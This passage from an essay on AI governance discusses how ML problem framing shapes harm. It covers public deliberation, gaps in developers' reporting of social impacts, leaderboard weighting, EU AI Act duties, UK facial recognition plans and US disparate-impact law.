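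Participants may also want incompatible things. Judges may worry about being blamed if a released defendant disappears, while defendants are harmed by needless detention. Wider public involvement wouldn't necessarily favour the gentler framing. Fishbane et al. found that laypeople tended to think people miss court on purpose, which made them less supportive of reminders and more supportive of punishment. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and other professionals were more likely to blame human error. In the United States the question is also partisan. Stotler (2025) notes in *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates* that an executive order in August 2025 threatened the federal funding of places that had abolished cash bail.

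But laypeople became more supportive of reminders when the researchers prompted them to consider human error. This supports using discussion rather than a poll, as *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) recommends for contentious policies. Discussion won't remove a real conflict of interest, so somebody still has to decide, and should have to explain the decision to those who lose out.

The hardest objection is that people who see a bad framing often can't stop it. CarCorp's borrowers weren't present when staff redefined a good lead, and a junior data scientist who objects may only delay a project. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) argues that toolkits should treat ethics as a collective task and help staff ask their leaders for time and resources. That might help where managers are sympathetic. New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation has gone a little further by giving city agencies preliminary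 guidance, *AI Public Participation and Engagement*, though it doesn't give the public a veto.

A stronger arrangement would specify before work begins which person or body outside the project team can end the project, and which results would require them to do so. In Amsterdam, the official in charge could stop the pilot, but the Participation Council could only advise.

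## What developers report and what rules require

An outside body that can end a project needs evidence of harm, some of which only the developer can provide. How much developers publish depends largely on the norms of their field and on legal requirements.

For a long time, the field expected papers to say very little about social harms. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The study covered more than 3,500 sentences and recorded every quality that a paper presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 4% rigorously connected the work to a societal need, and 68% mentioned no such need. One paper discussed a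 possible negative effect, and another acknowledged that there might be some.

Many of these papers presented general methods, and it is hard to say whom a faster training procedure might harm. The most cited papers also aren't typical, though other researchers are more likely to imitate them.

NeurIPS now uses a checklist to ask authors whether they discuss the positive and negative effects of their work on society. Its guidance mentions surveillance and decisions that unfairly affect particular groups. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a paper on models that estimate the time until an event such as death, includes the explanation that there are "no obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms". That is reasonable for a comparison of benchmarks. It would be less reasonable for a hospital that used such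 a model to choose whom to treat, but the checklist covers only research papers.

### General-purpose models have no fixed target

A fraud model is built to predict one outcome for one group of people, but a general-purpose language model is not. One customer might use the language model to mark essays and another to screen job applicants, so its developer can't say in advance what a false positive would be or who would be harmed by it.

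Much of the problem framing shifts to whoever writes the request. An employer who asks for "the ten strongest applicants" has not defined "strongest", and an auditor has no target variable to inspect. The employer knows the decision but little about the training data, while the opposite is true of the developer.

Developers can still measure some things without knowing how a model will be used, such as whether it produces stereotypes or how much energy its training took. They often publish the results in a model card or system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and limitations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. It checked them for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, performance gaps between groups,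 environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

Each source got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A vague mention earned 1, a concrete result without much explanation earned 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it earned 3. The table gives average scores for developers' reports in selected quarters:

| Quarter of release | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Gaps between groups | Environmental costs |
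|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Even in the last quarter, reporting on how performance differed between groups averaged below the level of a vague mention. The averages vary because each quarter covers a few models from different developers, so comparing a developer with its own past is more reliable. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias tests for its early language models but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on bias recovered in late 2025, while reporting on environmental impact kept falling. The study ends there, so it can't show whether the recovery lasted.

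Outsiders' evaluations scored an average of 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject but counted developers' reports even if they left the subject out. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a badly designed bias test could earn a 3 if the developer described it fully.

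Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes by sending it questions, but they can't measure the energy used to train it or find out what its data labellers earned. Only 15 of the 186 reports covered working conditions.

Ten interviews with people at companies and non-profit developers suggest why developers' reports have gaps. Some subjects lack good tests, and some organisations don't have the staff to run them. Other gaps are deliberate. One interviewee from a company called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies leave out their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. Ten people can't represent the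 whole industry, but their account fits the decline in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do.

### What the available measures cover

A developer who wanted to report more would have many measures to choose from. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorts them by the five kinds of social harm that Shelby and colleagues described earlier.

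| Kind of harm | Share of measures | Example of what they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 29.2% | How easily an attacker could recover personal data |
| Societal | 25.9% | How well people understand a model, or how much energy it uses |
| Allocative | 25.0% | The ratio of loan approvals between two groups |
| Representational | 13.1% | Stereotyped associations between words |
| Quality of service | 6.7% | Precision in each group |

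The societal measures concern only information and the environment. The researchers found none for cultural, economic or political damage.

Most measures also apply to a narrow part of the system. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output, and 25% how people interact with that output (some measures count more than once). A few assess the labels in a dataset, for instance by comparing how often each group has a positive label. That comparison would show that Black patients had lower recorded costs, but not whether cost was the right thing to record.

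Rismani and colleagues separate a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm itself. One measure, for example, gives the share of a model's sentences that contain offensive language. Such language is a hazard, and its effect depends on who reads it and where. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The measures can still be useful as early warnings before anyone is hurt. But only 27% of them came with a criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer could often report a number without saying whether it was acceptable.

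The review counts the measures that researchers have proposed, not how often anyone uses them. Its main search ended in August 2023, so newer measures may fill some of the gaps.

### Letting users decide what counts

Leaderboards compare general-purpose models, but they also reflect choices about use. On LMArena, now called Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

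About 30% of the questions were about programming and software, so developers' needs counted heavily in the ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were plain greetings such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner in 79% of them. Three Claude models ranked in the top five for data processing, although no Claude model made the top 20 overall.

A simplified, invented example shows how the mix of questions can decide the winner:

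overall win rate = sum over topics of (share of questions × win rate on that topic)

| | Programming | Other topics | Overall, with 30% programming | Overall, with no programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 48% | 54.6% | 48% |
| Model B | 50% | 54% | 52.8% | 54% |

Model A leads the general ranking, but a school that doesn't teach programming should prefer model B. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose topics, weight them and see the new ranking. Users can also read the questions behind each topic, because a label such as "mathematics" may cover both school algebra and research problems. Ten practitioners tried the tool, which is enough to suggest improvements but not to show that it helps people choose better models.

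Reweighting gives users some control over the framing. However, the tool divides questions by topic, so it can't show whether a model works less well for some pupils than for others. The votes also still measure which answer people preferred. In mathematics questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. A school that wants pupils to learn would need a different measure, even if it chose its topics carefully.

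### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties, which now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They start later, on 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

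Some of the duties relate closely to problem framing. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in its amended wording, requires developers to address their design choices and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The rules on technical documentation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, require developers to record what the system is designed to optimise for and the reasons for key design choices.

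The rules on performance are looser. The European Commission's *Article 15*, as it stood in spring 2026, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a figure or name a metric. Developers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include performance for specific groups "when appropriate", according to the European Commission's website.

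Some organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27*, in its May 2026 wording, covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring model is therefore exempt. The assessment has to describe:

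- how the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they risk
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The organisation must send the results to a regulator and update them if circumstances change. The article doesn't require the organisation to consult the people affected or wait for approval.

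### Meeting the duties without changing the target

Suppose a developer sold the American health-cost algorithm in the EU as a high-risk system, and a public hospital used it. They could fill in the paperwork like this:

| What the Act asks for | Possible answer | What the answer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Next year's cost indicates need for care | Equal costs may not mean equal need in every group |
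| Data as free of errors as possible | Insurers record costs carefully | A correct bill can be a poor measure of illness |
| Accuracy and the metric used | Predicted costs are close to actual costs | The metric doesn't involve patients' health |
| Performance for specific groups | Cost predictions are equally good for Black and White patients | Black patients are sicker at the same score |
| Risks of harm and human oversight | Some patients may miss out, but doctors review the list | Doctors corrected little of the racial gap |

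A regulator could reject these answers. A developer that took seriously the duty to look for discriminatory bias would compare cost with patients' health records and find the gap. A regulator could also challenge the assumption that cost indicates need once the developer had written it down. But the Act leaves the choice of comparison open, and its standard for data depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the developer defines, so the cost data would be almost perfect if the stated purpose were to predict spending.

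The duty to consider feedback has a similar limit. It could help identify problems in a policing model that learns from arrests it helped to cause, but it is less likely to do so for a model like the one for pneumonia, whose data reflected doctors' decisions from before the model existed.

Individual countries may be able to require more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the assessment for public bodies is a minimum standard, whereas the duties on developers are the same throughout the EU. If so, a country could require its welfare agencies to justify their choice of target but couldn't require the same of the companies that sell them models. The July amendment may also make group-level testing easier because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

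### British plans for police facial recognition

Britain has announced rules for police facial recognition but has not yet passed them. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), the government promised that police technologies would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. A statutory code would set standards, and a new watchdog could go to court to stop a police force that broke the rules.

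Many details of the plan are missing. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament when the commissioner wrote on 17 November.

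Tests by age, gender or race alone could also miss problems that affect a combined group, such as Black women. No accuracy test would determine whose photographs belong in the database.

The announcement contains an example of how success depends on the framing. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. All 86 matches were correct if the program's task was to recognise registered offenders, but only 8% of the stops succeeded if its task was to find people breaking the rules. People would disagree about whether the other 79 checks were worthwhile or needlessly intrusive, but the false positive rate for face matching would be the same either way.

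### Disparate impact in the United States

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Rismani and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's.

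In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. This made federal agencies less likely to investigate on workers' behalf, but the order did not repeal Title VII, which lets workers bring their own lawsuits.

Disparate-impact law can address a model's framing more directly than a documentation requirement can. If a model that predicted sales figures excluded far more women than men, the employer would have to show that using it was job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer could be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, which might be a model that predicts something else. But an employer that selects groups at similar rates may never have to defend its choice of target, even if the model rejects good applicants from every group. Someone also has to bring the case, which is difficult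 for applicants who don't know that a model screened them or how it treated others.
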